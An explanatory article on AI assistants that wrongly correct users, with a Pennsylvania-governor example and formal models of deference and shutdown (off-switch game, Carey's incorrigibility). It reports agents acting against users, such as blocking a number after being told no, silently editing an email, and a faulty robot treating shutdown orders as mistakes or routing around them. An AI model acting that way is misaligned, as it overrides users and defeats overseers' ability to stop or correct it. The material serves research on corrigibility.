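# When the AI assistant, not the user, holds the false belief

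## What it means for the assistant to be the one who is wrong

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person, usually through written conversation. Most run on a large language model, a statistical system that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. When an assistant and a user disagree about a fact, the assistant is sometimes the one who is wrong. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to the governor of Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro. The assistant replies that the governor is Tom Wolf and suggests correcting the name. The user objects that Shapiro has been governor since January 2023. The assistant answers that this is a common mix-up, that Shapiro is the state's attorney general, and that the letter should go to Wolf.

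The user is right. Shapiro was attorney general before becoming governor, and this assistant's training text stops in 2022. Its reply is a wrong correction, which means telling a user who is right that they are mistaken. The user's objection is pushback, the term for any objection to an answer the model has given.

### Four ways a disagreement can go

If a question has only two possible answers and the user and the assistant disagree, one of them must be right. Whichever it is, the assistant can insist or give way, which makes four cases.

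| | The assistant insists | The assistant gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant is right** | Sound correction, no error | Sycophancy; unsupported yielding if the user objected without giving evidence |
| **The user is right** | Wrong correction; stubbornness if the assistant keeps its answer despite a valid correction | No error if the user gave good reason (warranted updating); otherwise a right answer by luck |

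Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, draw a similar grid by comparing the user's claim, the model's response and the true answer. In their example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, which they label sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6 and the model had insisted on 5, they would call it incorrect disagreement. The same label covers cases where both are wrong, such as when the user says 5 and the model says 7. Their main analysis includes only questions to which the model demonstrably knows the answer, so that ignorance isn't mistaken for flattery. This makes sense in a study of flattery, but it excludes the most commonly imagined kind of wrong correction, in which a model that does not know the answer contradicts a person who does.

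Sycophancy is the opposite failure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes it as giving a user's assertion more weight than the evidence warrants. Its test for a change of answer is the support available at the time, because the model has no other access to the truth. That support can be good even when the answer is false, or weak when it is true. An assistant that switches from Wolf to Shapiro only because the user sounded annoyed names the right governor, but the same habit will mislead it when an annoyed user is wrong.

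The content of the user's objection therefore matters a great deal. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates messages that only express disagreement ("are you sure?") from those that bring new information, such as a reference note. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) classifies follow-up messages by what the user does (asks again, agrees, or says the answer is wrong) and by whether the message names an answer. The letter-writer disagrees, names an answer and adds a date that anyone can look up. An assistant that still answered "Wolf" after reading a news report of Shapiro's inauguration would be stubborn in the table's sense.

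Guarding against one of these failures can make the other more likely. An assistant could avoid sycophancy by never giving way, but then all its wrong corrections would stand. If it always gave way, it would never hold out against a user who was right, but it would also confirm every mistake users brought to it.

### Contradicting a user and acting against one

When an assistant wrongly corrects a user, the user still decides what to do. The letter-writer can check a website, ignore the advice and write to Shapiro. That freedom is less useful when the user has no easy way to check, or when the assistant's manner makes checking seem pointless. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) makes this criticism of chatbots that denied the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, arguing that a confident denial can make people who were right believe that somebody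 has manipulated them.

If the same assistant had access to the user's email, it might silently change "Shapiro" to "Wolf" and send the letter. This would be an override, in which the assistant acts against what the user said or did instead of only disagreeing. The user might not find out until a week later, if at all.

An assistant that overrides a request in this way usually acts on an inferred goal, meaning what it concludes the user wants rather than what the user asked for. Here the inferred goal was correct, since the user did want to reach the governor, but the assistant acted badly on it because of its false belief about who governs. Assistants still have to make such inferences. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them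 and asks that requests be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. When a programmer asks for one bug to be fixed, the model should point out other bugs but need not fix them. If it disagrees with the programmer's chosen fix, it can object but should still carry it out. The constitution thus gives the assistant much more room to disagree with a request than to override it.

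Goal inference can also fail without any factual error about the world causing it. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that operate a phone, describes one that concluded its user wanted to go shopping, opened a shopping app and started browsing, though nobody had asked and the user had no such routine. Another saw a text message from someone who said he was Bob and this was his new number. It asked the user whether to act and was clearly told no, but it still classified the message as spam and blocked the number. Asking first did not protect the user because the agent did not follow the answer. If Bob really had changed his number, his later messages might never arrive, so the user would see nothing to object to. Assistance games treat this problem formally, using mathematical models in which a machine serves a person whose goals it must learn from that person's behaviour.

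### Where the error comes from

The best-known source of an assistant's errors is hallucination, in which a model produces a false statement as if it were fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

Outdated knowledge produces statements that used to be true. A model has little or no training data from after its knowledge cutoff, so one with a 2022 cutoff may still tell a user that "the governor is Tom Wolf." *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this error from invention. Its example model has a cutoff in September 2022. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model names Tuchel, a former coach. Asked the same about the club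 NK Lokomotiva, it names a man who does not appear in the paper's record of the club's coaches. A user who saw only the two answers could not tell which was outdated and which was invented.

The assistant also can't simply consult its cutoff, because the cutoff isn't a single clear date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tries to locate cutoffs by testing models, reports that a model can have several partial cutoffs, perhaps because it was trained in stages. Some models also state a cutoff that is too early, yet make up events from well after their real one.

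Miscalibrated confidence differs because it concerns how firmly the assistant holds a belief. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it through weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. An assistant that says it is 99% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time is badly calibrated. Miscalibration need not add any false beliefs, but it affects how the assistant states the ones it already has, and so whether the letter-writer reads "my information may be out of date, but I have Wolf as governor" or a flat correction.

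Kalai and colleagues trace overconfidence partly to the way developers test models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so a model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess and to sound specific.

"Confidence" can refer to several quantities. Tran measures four: the number a model outputs when asked how confident it is, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, the probability it assigns to "true" when prompted to judge that answer, and a reading from its internal activity. Confidence figures from papers that use different measures may not be comparable.

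### How a language model comes to "believe" something

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a simple question-answering system has none, because its basic function is to generate likely continuations of text, though it allows that the idea of belief at least makes sense for some larger systems built around a model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an easy argument that models do have beliefs, since they seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A sceptic would reply that seeming to know something is not the same as knowing it.

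A more modest approach, the interpretationist view, avoids most of this dispute. On this view, a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent that holds the belief predicts its actions well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from this view and turns it into a test. They infer a model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from its answers to some prompts, and check whether that number predicts its other answers, including decisions and bets. In this sense, which implies nothing about inner experience, the assistant believes that Wolf is governor if it names Wolf when asked, "corrects" people who name Shapiro and addresses the envelope to Wolf.

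Such a belief can come from training, from the conversation or from a tool.

Training stores patterns in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. These patterns work well for spelling and grammar but badly for arbitrary facts. No rule connects a person to a birthday, so the date has to appear in the training text, preferably often, for the model to learn it. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for an idealised version of this problem. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, then a model that has had only basic training should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The proof uses Alan Turing's estimator, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The bound assumes error-free training text, but real text contains misconceptions that models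 can copy. Models can also make mistakes because they process text in chunks. A model that receives the word DEEPSEEK in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" can miscount its Ds.

The conversation supplies the second kind of material: the user's messages, any documents the user has pasted in, and the assistant's own earlier replies. Shapira and colleagues use the term "in-context updating" for revising an answer in light of such material. This lets a user correct an outdated belief during the conversation or introduce a false one. The assistant's earlier mistakes also stay in the conversation, and its later replies build on them.

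Tools such as web search add information from outside the model. A search for the governor of Pennsylvania would have settled the letter-writer's case in seconds. But an assistant with a search tool does not always use it. According to CJR, live search takes time and computing power, so chatbot platforms use automated routing to decide which questions need it. The routing can skip a search even when the model's trained knowledge is inadequate. This is most likely when the model already has a ready answer, which may be outdated.

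### Why the assistant cannot simply notice

In a 2011 talk (transcript on Amara), the writer Kathryn Schulz asked her audience how it feels to be wrong. They described embarrassment, but she pointed out that this is how it feels to discover you are wrong. Until then, being wrong "feels like being right." A language model can have the same problem whether or not it feels anything. Elbadry and colleagues observe that outdated answers are as fluent and confident as correct ones, so rereading its own answer tells the assistant little about whether it is wrong.

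Part of the difficulty is logical and would face any consistent reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* considers an agent that gives a claim a probability above 0.99 and knows that it does. The agent cannot consistently also think there is more than a 5% chance that it is confidently wrong, meaning that it gives the claim a probability above 0.99 and the claim is false. Since the agent is certain of its own confidence, the chance it gives to being confidently wrong is the chance it gives to the claim being false, which is below 1%. To accept a chance above 5%, it would have to lower its confidence in the claim to under 95%, and then it would no longer be confident in the original sense. An assistant can consistently hold that about five in a hundred of the statements it is 95% sure of are false, but it cannot tell which ones.

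The warning that a belief may be false has to come from something other than the belief itself. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Nothing about the patient has changed, but the doctor should become less sure and check again. An assistant can have similar evidence about itself, such as today's date set against its cutoff, a poor record on questions of this type, a search result, or an objection from a user who lives in Pennsylvania. Some warnings deserve less weight. If a known practical joker smirks and says he has drugged your coffee, you may keep trusting your eyes. Other cases fall between these two, such as an eyewitness who saw a murder at close range and then learns that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. According to the encyclopedia, there is no obvious general rule for these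 cases. Most pushback from users probably belongs among them.

Researchers can sometimes look inside the model instead. Elbadry and colleagues train a separate classifier on a model's internal activity to pick up signs of an outdated fact that the model's expressed confidence does not reveal. This warning also comes from outside the belief itself, and users see no difference until a developer makes the assistant respond to it.

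### What different kinds of evidence can show

Since the assistant cannot report which of its beliefs are false, research on wrong corrections depends on someone who knows the answer independently. Tests of knowledge and calibration use questions with settled answers. They can show how often a model is wrong and whether its confidence predicts its errors, but a model that answers a question wrong on its own might still immediately accept a correction from a user who knows better. Testing this requires experiments in which a scripted user is right and the model is wrong. These experiments can isolate the effect of a single phrase or piece of evidence, but their scripted users never get tired or give up.

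Experiments on people can test whether a real person abandons a correct belief. Reported cases show that a failure happens in ordinary use, and sometimes preserve the exact sequence of messages and actions. They don't show how often it happens, because nobody counts the conversations that went well, and a user whom the assistant has talked out of a true belief has no reason to report anything. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions about the person and the machine, but not whether real assistants satisfy those assumptions.

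Trials of remedies compare gates, the rules that decide whether an assistant corrects, checks, asks, defers or overrides. These trials need cases where the user is wrong as well as cases where the user is right, because a gate that always deferred would get a perfect score if the user were always right.

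## Mathematical models of an assistant that misjudges what the user wants

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a café is closed, and its user starts walking towards it. People do sometimes walk to a closed café. Say this user would do so 5% of the time, and would walk to an open one 60% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new chance that the café is closed:

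(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.105 ≈ 43%

The user has said nothing, but the assistant should now think the café is more likely open than closed. The walk is strong evidence because it is twelve times as likely if the café is open as if it is closed.

The result depends on how much doubt the assistant started with. If it started at 99%, the same walk lowers the chance only to 89%. If it started at 100%, the walk changes nothing, because the formula returns 100% whatever the user does. If a second person with independent information also headed for the café, an assistant that started at 90% would drop to about 6%, while one that started at 100% would stay there and conclude that both people were mistaken.

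An assistant that is certain the café is closed can explain the user's walk only by assuming something about the user. It may assume that the user doesn't know the café is closed, and lead them to another one. Or it may assume that the user knows and only wants some exercise. If the café is open, both explanations are wrong, and the assistant has inferred a goal from its own error.

### Allowing for mistakes on one side only

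The certain assistant has a misspecified model, meaning that its assumptions exclude the truth, so more data may not correct it. Steinhardt and Evans also use a café example in an AI Alignment Forum post about learning human values from behaviour. Their algorithm assumes that people know everything relevant, so when someone travels to a café that has already closed, it infers that the person wanted something like a walk, not a drink. They also describe the reverse problem, in which a person knows more than the algorithm assumes and a good plan can look irrational. A user who is right about the café can be misread in the same way.

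An algorithm can make such mistakes and still predict behaviour accurately. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an algorithm that allows for a person's ignorance by inferring their preferences and beliefs together. It describes a person by what they like, what they believe, how strongly they favour immediate rewards and how randomly they act, and gives most weight to the descriptions that make the observed behaviour likely. In one example, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have gone the long way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop,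 or they may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. The algorithm gives weight to both explanations. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route suggests that they like noodles. Otherwise, the route is no evidence of whether they do. The researchers also asked 40 people to explain the route in their own words, and the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the algorithm ranked highest.

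This approach accounts for the person's errors but not the algorithm's. The noodle shop really is closed, and the algorithm receives that fact as part of the problem. If its map wrongly marked an open shop as closed, the algorithm could attribute a well-informed customer's trip to ignorance, at least until the customer went in and ate.

### When it pays to let the user decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very simple assistance game to examine when a machine that aims only to serve a person gains by letting that person stop it. A robot, which stands for any automated system, is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the robot does not. Switching the robot off is worth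 zero.

If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. This holds even when the robot is very confident. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting for approval from a person who never makes mistakes is worth 9, because the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. Now suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. They approve the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e. Waiting is better than acting at once if e is below 2/11,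 or about 18%.

With the same payoffs, a robot that assigns probability p to the good outcome should wait if the person's error rate is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Waiting is better while the person errs less than |
|---|---|
| 70% | 46% of the time |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | never better |

Miscalibration can lead a robot to act alone when it should wait for a person's decision. Suppose a robot is 99% confident that each action of this sort is good, when only 90% are, and the person errs 10% of the time. By the robot's estimate, it should act alone, because the person's error rate is well above the 2% threshold. But waiting is really worth 7.9 and acting only 7. A robot wrongly certain of the +10 payoff expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from waiting, where e is the person's error rate. It therefore expects waiting to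 add nothing if the person never errs, and to lower the payoff otherwise.

The two kinds of human error may differ in how often they occur and how much harm they do. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general version of the calculation with separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the worked case, waiting is worth 9(1 − f) − 2m, where f is the share of good actions the person blocks and m is the share of bad ones they let through. If the person approves everything, waiting is worth 7, the same as acting alone, so the robot gains nothing by asking. If they block every bad action but also more than about 22% of good ones, waiting is worth less than acting alone.

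Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the case in which the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting is then

σ² × (how strongly approval responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first part grows with the robot's doubt, but only if the person is more likely to approve better actions. If the person's choice has nothing to do with the action's value, the robot has no reason to let the person switch it off. The paper's example is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car should not offer this passenger an off switch, because it has little doubt about its task and a toddler could not judge a driving fault.

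A designer might give the robot more doubt than the evidence justifies in order to make it safe. In the simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, which is an argument for calibrating an assistant's uncertainty rather than increasing it across the board.

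### Learning what a person wants from their orders

The off-switch game does not specify how the robot forms its beliefs. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot learns them from the person's orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Every action has a set of features, such as strength, sweetness and temperature for a coffee machine, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of those features. The person knows the weights, and the robot has to estimate them. In the simulations there are 10 actions and 10 features, and the simulated person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake, mostly when the options are close in value.

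A robot that learns what a person wants can combine all the orders so far, while one that always obeys can do no better than the latest order. If a customer has ordered black coffee forty times and then presses the button for milk, the press may well be a slip. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person ever errs, the best learning robot does better on average than an obedient one, and that it can do so only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, it obeys only when the order is right. The best robot always obeys a person who never errs. The more erratic the person, the more the robot eventually gains by not always obeying, though it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

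That argument for overrides assumes that the robot's model can represent what the person actually wants. Milli and colleagues then show that when the model lacks some of the features the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. A coffee machine that has no concept of caffeine might treat a customer's evening orders for decaf as slips and keep serving regular. When the model instead has extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it needs to at first, but it still learns the right weights and eventually gains as much as possible. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore err toward including extra features.

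Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes matters less for some robots than for others. A maximum-likelihood robot chooses the weights that make the observed orders most likely. If it assumes the wrong error rate, all its estimated weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so it still ranks actions in the same order and behaves the same way. The theoretically best robot instead starts from a prior, its beliefs before any orders arrive, and averages over all possible weights. If it assumes the person is more erratic than they are, it relies too heavily on its prior and too little on their orders. An assistant that underrates its users' competence could make the same error.

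Milli and colleagues also give the maximum-likelihood robot a way to detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys the first ten orders. It also fits its model to each order alone and checks whether the fitted model recommends the action that the person ordered. A model with enough features should nearly always pass, since there are usually some preferences that make a single order the best choice. A model in which customers want only more coffee or less can explain an order for a small cup or a large one, but never a medium. If too many of the ten orders fail the check, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the plain learner when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

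### Errors that remove the reason to obey

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a small error can defeat this sort of reasoning. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In the central example, a risky plan is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. The robot usually has the right payoffs, but one time in ten a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes the plan is worth either +2 or +54. Both are more than 1, so it follows the plan whatever the person orders. The sign error and the −50 plan coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the person's average payoff. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person would be better off without the robot.

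Adding an off switch does not help if the robot can choose whether to respond to it. The faulty robot calculates that no sensible person would ever order a shutdown, so it treats the order as one of the person's rare mistakes. In the café example, the assistant that is certain explains away its user's behaviour in the same way.

Carey then tries several repairs. If the designer forces the robot to shut down when told, the person can order the safe action first and then a shutdown if the robot disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can find a path on which the shutdown order never reaches it, the faulty version takes that path. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, so it does nothing useful. Carey concludes that the ability to stop the system should be in a small, separate module that engineers can verify, so that the module still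 works when the system's beliefs about rewards, actions or probabilities are wrong.

Carey also describes a robot that passes the ten-order test while doing the wrong thing. The person repeatedly orders a good action, but the robot's model of the world doesn't distinguish it from a worse one, and the robot performs the worse one every time. By its own reckoning, the robot predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the test and goes on choosing the worse action indefinitely. This is one of the few examples in this literature where the robot's error concerns the world and not the person's goals. The assistant that believed Tom Wolf was still governor of Pennsylvania could fail in a similar way. If it treats "write to the governor" and "write to Wolf" as the same action, it can predict every instruction to write to the governor and still send each letter to Wolf.

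Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reviewed earlier proposals and found none that gives a system reason to accept correction in all of the plausible simple examples. They define an obedient system as one that always shuts down when the person asks, whatever it believes. This guarantees that the person does not lose out on average if two more conditions hold. The person must ask for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, stopping would be better than continuing, and stopping must never leave them worse off than a neutral baseline. The second condition gives an assistant with access to files or email a reason not to leave a task in a state where the user can no longer safely interrupt it.

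### When the assistant really does know something the user does not

So far the person has known at least as much as the robot about what matters. Real users often don't, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cover this. In its example, a user wants to delete some files, and the assistant has some code for the job. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

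| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **User has version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **User has version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code, without revealing which code it has. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average of +3 and −5 is negative. A user with version 2.0 should approve, since the average of −1 and +5 is positive. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better if it runs old code without asking, which loses at most 1, and asks only when it has new code. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. In one of the four cases, this assistant helps a user who would have refused if asked.

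Acting without permission is legitimate here because the assistant's private information is true. But suppose the assistant misreads which kind of code it has at rate m, in either direction, and nobody allows for this. The expected payoff then falls to 7/4 − 2m, which is below 1 once m exceeds 3/8. This threshold is high only because the crash in this example does little harm, and it would fall quickly if the crash were worse.

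The assistant can instead tell the user which kind of code it has. The user then knows everything relevant and approves only the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always letting the user decide is among the best policies. If the user can tell the assistant everything, the assistant can safely decide alone. An assistant that works through written conversation can often state its reason, so the user's ignorance alone seldom justifies a silent override.

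Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the best assistant ask less often. This happens in a variation with three operating-system versions, even though the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less. Limited communication can have the same effect, because the assistant's decision to ask is itself a signal, and a change in what each side knows can change what is most useful to signal. If the user does not think about why the assistant is asking, giving the user more information can even lower the payoff. Developers therefore can't assume that an assistant will defer more when the user knows more or the assistant knows less. Garber and colleagues do not establish how often such cases arise outside their constructed examples.

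### What recent work changes

Some work from 2025 and 2026 makes these games more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies an assistance game to Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told what the structure is. People judged the assistant considerably more helpful than one trained by a more conventional method, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. This shows the approach can work beyond toy problems. But training such an assistant requires a model of how people respond to it, and if that model is poor, the assistant may do badly with real users. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for an assistant and a person, who is always the informed party, to learn to work together over repeated rounds.

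In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuild the off-switch game with a robot that learns a person's preferences from a set of choices. They prove that when the person sometimes errs, the robot will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about those preferences. A system that produces a single best estimate, as many standard neural networks do, behaves like the robot that was certain of +10.

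They also find that people can seem less reliable than they are when they have to choose between two options they cannot rank. Someone in that position, perhaps because one option saves money and the other follows company policy, may pick differently on different days. The person then looks erratic to the robot, which has less reason to defer. Developers often train language models on forced choices like this between two answers. For shutdown instructions, Benavoli and colleagues propose strict priority over every other goal, so that no expected benefit from finishing a task can outweigh the order to stop. Like Carey's separate module, this rule does not depend on the robot's estimate of who is right.

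*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. The assistant asks because it has learned from rewards when asking is worthwhile, rather than because it is uncertain about the person's goals. That could be easier to build into a real system. But an assistant that has learned from past cases when to ask may have no reason to ask about a fact that has since changed.

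Other recent papers study narrower versions of the problem but keep its central assumption. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the off-switch decision to the probability that the person prefers the action and the probability that the person will choose rationally. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot helps a person build a shape from blocks, but only the person knows the target. Both start with the same probabilities for the possible targets, and each knows this. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of part of the work by Benavoli and colleagues, also assumes shared starting beliefs but says this is unlikely to hold in real applications. An assistant and a user who disagree about whether the café is open have different starting beliefs.

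Several new systems deal with false beliefs about the world, but the user's rather than the assistant's. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers a person's mental limitations and current state of mind while helping them. It assumes that people accept direct advice when they are unsure and trust their own judgement when they are confident. If so, a wrong correction will do the most harm to users who are right but hesitant. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether assistants notice when a user's beliefs are false. In one example, the user's request rests on a mistaken belief about which Python environment is right for the task.

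In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot compares its own map of a building's objects with its estimate of where a person thinks those objects are. If an object on the map is too far from every place where the robot thinks the person expects one, the robot counts the person's belief as incorrect and may notify them. Suppose the person has moved a mug since the robot last looked. The robot's map is now out of date, but the robot counts the person's belief as incorrect, because the procedure never treats a mismatch as evidence that the map is wrong.

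The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) ignores a false belief unless the belief is stopping the person from finishing a task. This rule should prevent some wrong corrections, since a user who is right will often be making progress. It offers less protection when the user is stuck for another reason and the robot blames a true belief.

### How far the results apply to mistaken facts

In most of these models, the assistant is wrong about what the user wants, whereas in the Pennsylvania example it was wrong about a fact. The arithmetic of the off-switch game still applies, because it doesn't depend on why an action's value is uncertain. Suppose changing "Shapiro" to "Wolf" in the letter is worth +10 if Wolf is governor and −20 if he isn't. An assistant that is 90% sure of Wolf should ask, provided its user is wrong about such things less than 18% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge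 in a footnote that even a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may lack a fact that the person has, and so choose something that the person knows to be disastrous.

The 90% must be the assistant's confidence after it has read the draft. The user wrote "Shapiro", which is evidence just as the walk to the café is, so an assistant that was 90% sure before reading the draft should be less sure afterward. How much less depends on how reliable users are on that kind of question, and speech raises complications that a walk does not.

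The benefit also depends on the user knowing the relevant fact. People usually know which coffee they like, so the models can reasonably treat them as experts on their own goals, but not on every other subject. A user may be almost infallible about their job title, fairly reliable about their state's governor and no better than chance about a drug interaction. A single error rate for each user, like the one in the worked case, would make an assistant defer too much on some of these questions and too little on others.

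The learning results apply less well to false beliefs about facts. Milli and colleagues' robot can recover from a poor start because each order is evidence about the preferences it is trying to learn. Nothing in that process corrects a false belief that the robot uses to interpret the orders. More letters addressed to Shapiro will help only if the assistant's model allows that Shapiro might be governor. Milli and colleagues advise including too many features rather than too few. By analogy, the assistant should allow that its information might be out of date, though none of these papers proves this for facts.

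The people in these models are also much simpler than real users. They make mistakes at random or according to a simple formula, and in most of the games they face no penalty for answering questions. In the worked case, asking a perfect judge gains 2, so the assistant should just act if the interruption loses the user more than that. Garber and colleagues point to earlier work showing that the off-switch game's main results require feedback to carry no penalty. If a real assistant asks about every small step, its user will also soon start approving everything without reading it. Trials, rather than proofs, are needed to find out whether particular rules for asking work with real assistants.

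The user in the off-switch game also knows the value of the action and can't be persuaded otherwise. A real assistant usually explains itself when it asks, and the explanation may contain the same false belief as the plan. If it asks, "Shapiro is the attorney general, so shall I change this to Wolf?", some users who were right will say yes, and the letter will go to the wrong person. In the worked case, if every user said yes whenever the action was bad, the value of asking would fall from 9 to 7, the same as the value of not asking.

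## How much weight the user's word should carry in a disagreement

A simple formula shows how sure an assistant should be of its answer once a user has contradicted it.

Take a question with only two possible answers, such as whether a museum opens on Mondays. The assistant gets a share a of such questions right and the user gets a share u right. Suppose their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. The assistant is right and the user wrong with probability a(1 − u), and the user is right and the assistant wrong with probability (1 − a)u. Once they have disagreed, the chance P that the assistant is right is therefore

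P = a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + (1 − a)u]

| Assistant's accuracy | P if the user is right 60% of the time | P if 90% | P if 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 31% | 8% |
| 90% | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% | 67% |

An assistant that is right 90% of the time has good reason to keep its answer when a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees, but it is probably wrong if the user is right 98% of the time. In 1,000 questions, the assistant and the more accurate user would disagree on 116, and the user would be right on 98 of those. Those 98 cases include nearly all of the assistant's 100 mistakes. An assistant can therefore be highly accurate overall and still usually be wrong when a knowledgeable user disagrees.

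Overconfidence does the most damage in these disagreements. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time but believes it is right 99% of the time, and a user who is right 90% of the time contradicts it. The assistant will estimate a 92% chance that it is right, when the true chance is 31%. How much real models overestimate their own accuracy has to be measured.

In the formula, u should be the user's accuracy on occasions like this one, not the accuracy of a person picked at random. Someone who volunteers a date, or mentions having visited the museum last Monday, is more likely to be right than someone who was asked and guessed. The user's and assistant's errors may also not be independent, since both can have relied on the same outdated web page. Shared mistakes don't lead to disagreements, which shifts the odds toward whichever of them is more accurate. If the assistant is right 90% of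 the time and the user 60%, independent errors would make both wrong on 4% of questions. If they are both wrong on 8%, P rises from 86% to 94%.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a user plans a Monday museum trip for some friends, and the assistant believes the museum is closed on Mondays. If the assistant is right but keeps quiet, the group wastes a journey, a loss we value at $60 and label Cm, for a missed correction. If the assistant is wrong and talks the user out of going, the group misses a good day out, a loss we value at $40 and label Cw, for a wrong correction.

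Keeping quiet loses P·Cm on average, and correcting loses (1 − P)·Cw. Correcting is better when

P > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

which here means when P is above 40%. If assistant and user are each right 90% of the time, P is 50%, so correcting (an average loss of $20) beats keeping quiet (a loss of $30). But the assistant could also look at the museum's website. A check that settles the matter removes whichever loss the assistant would otherwise have accepted, so it is worth paying for only if it costs less than the smaller of P·Cm and (1 − P)·Cw. Here that is $20, and looking at a website costs far less.

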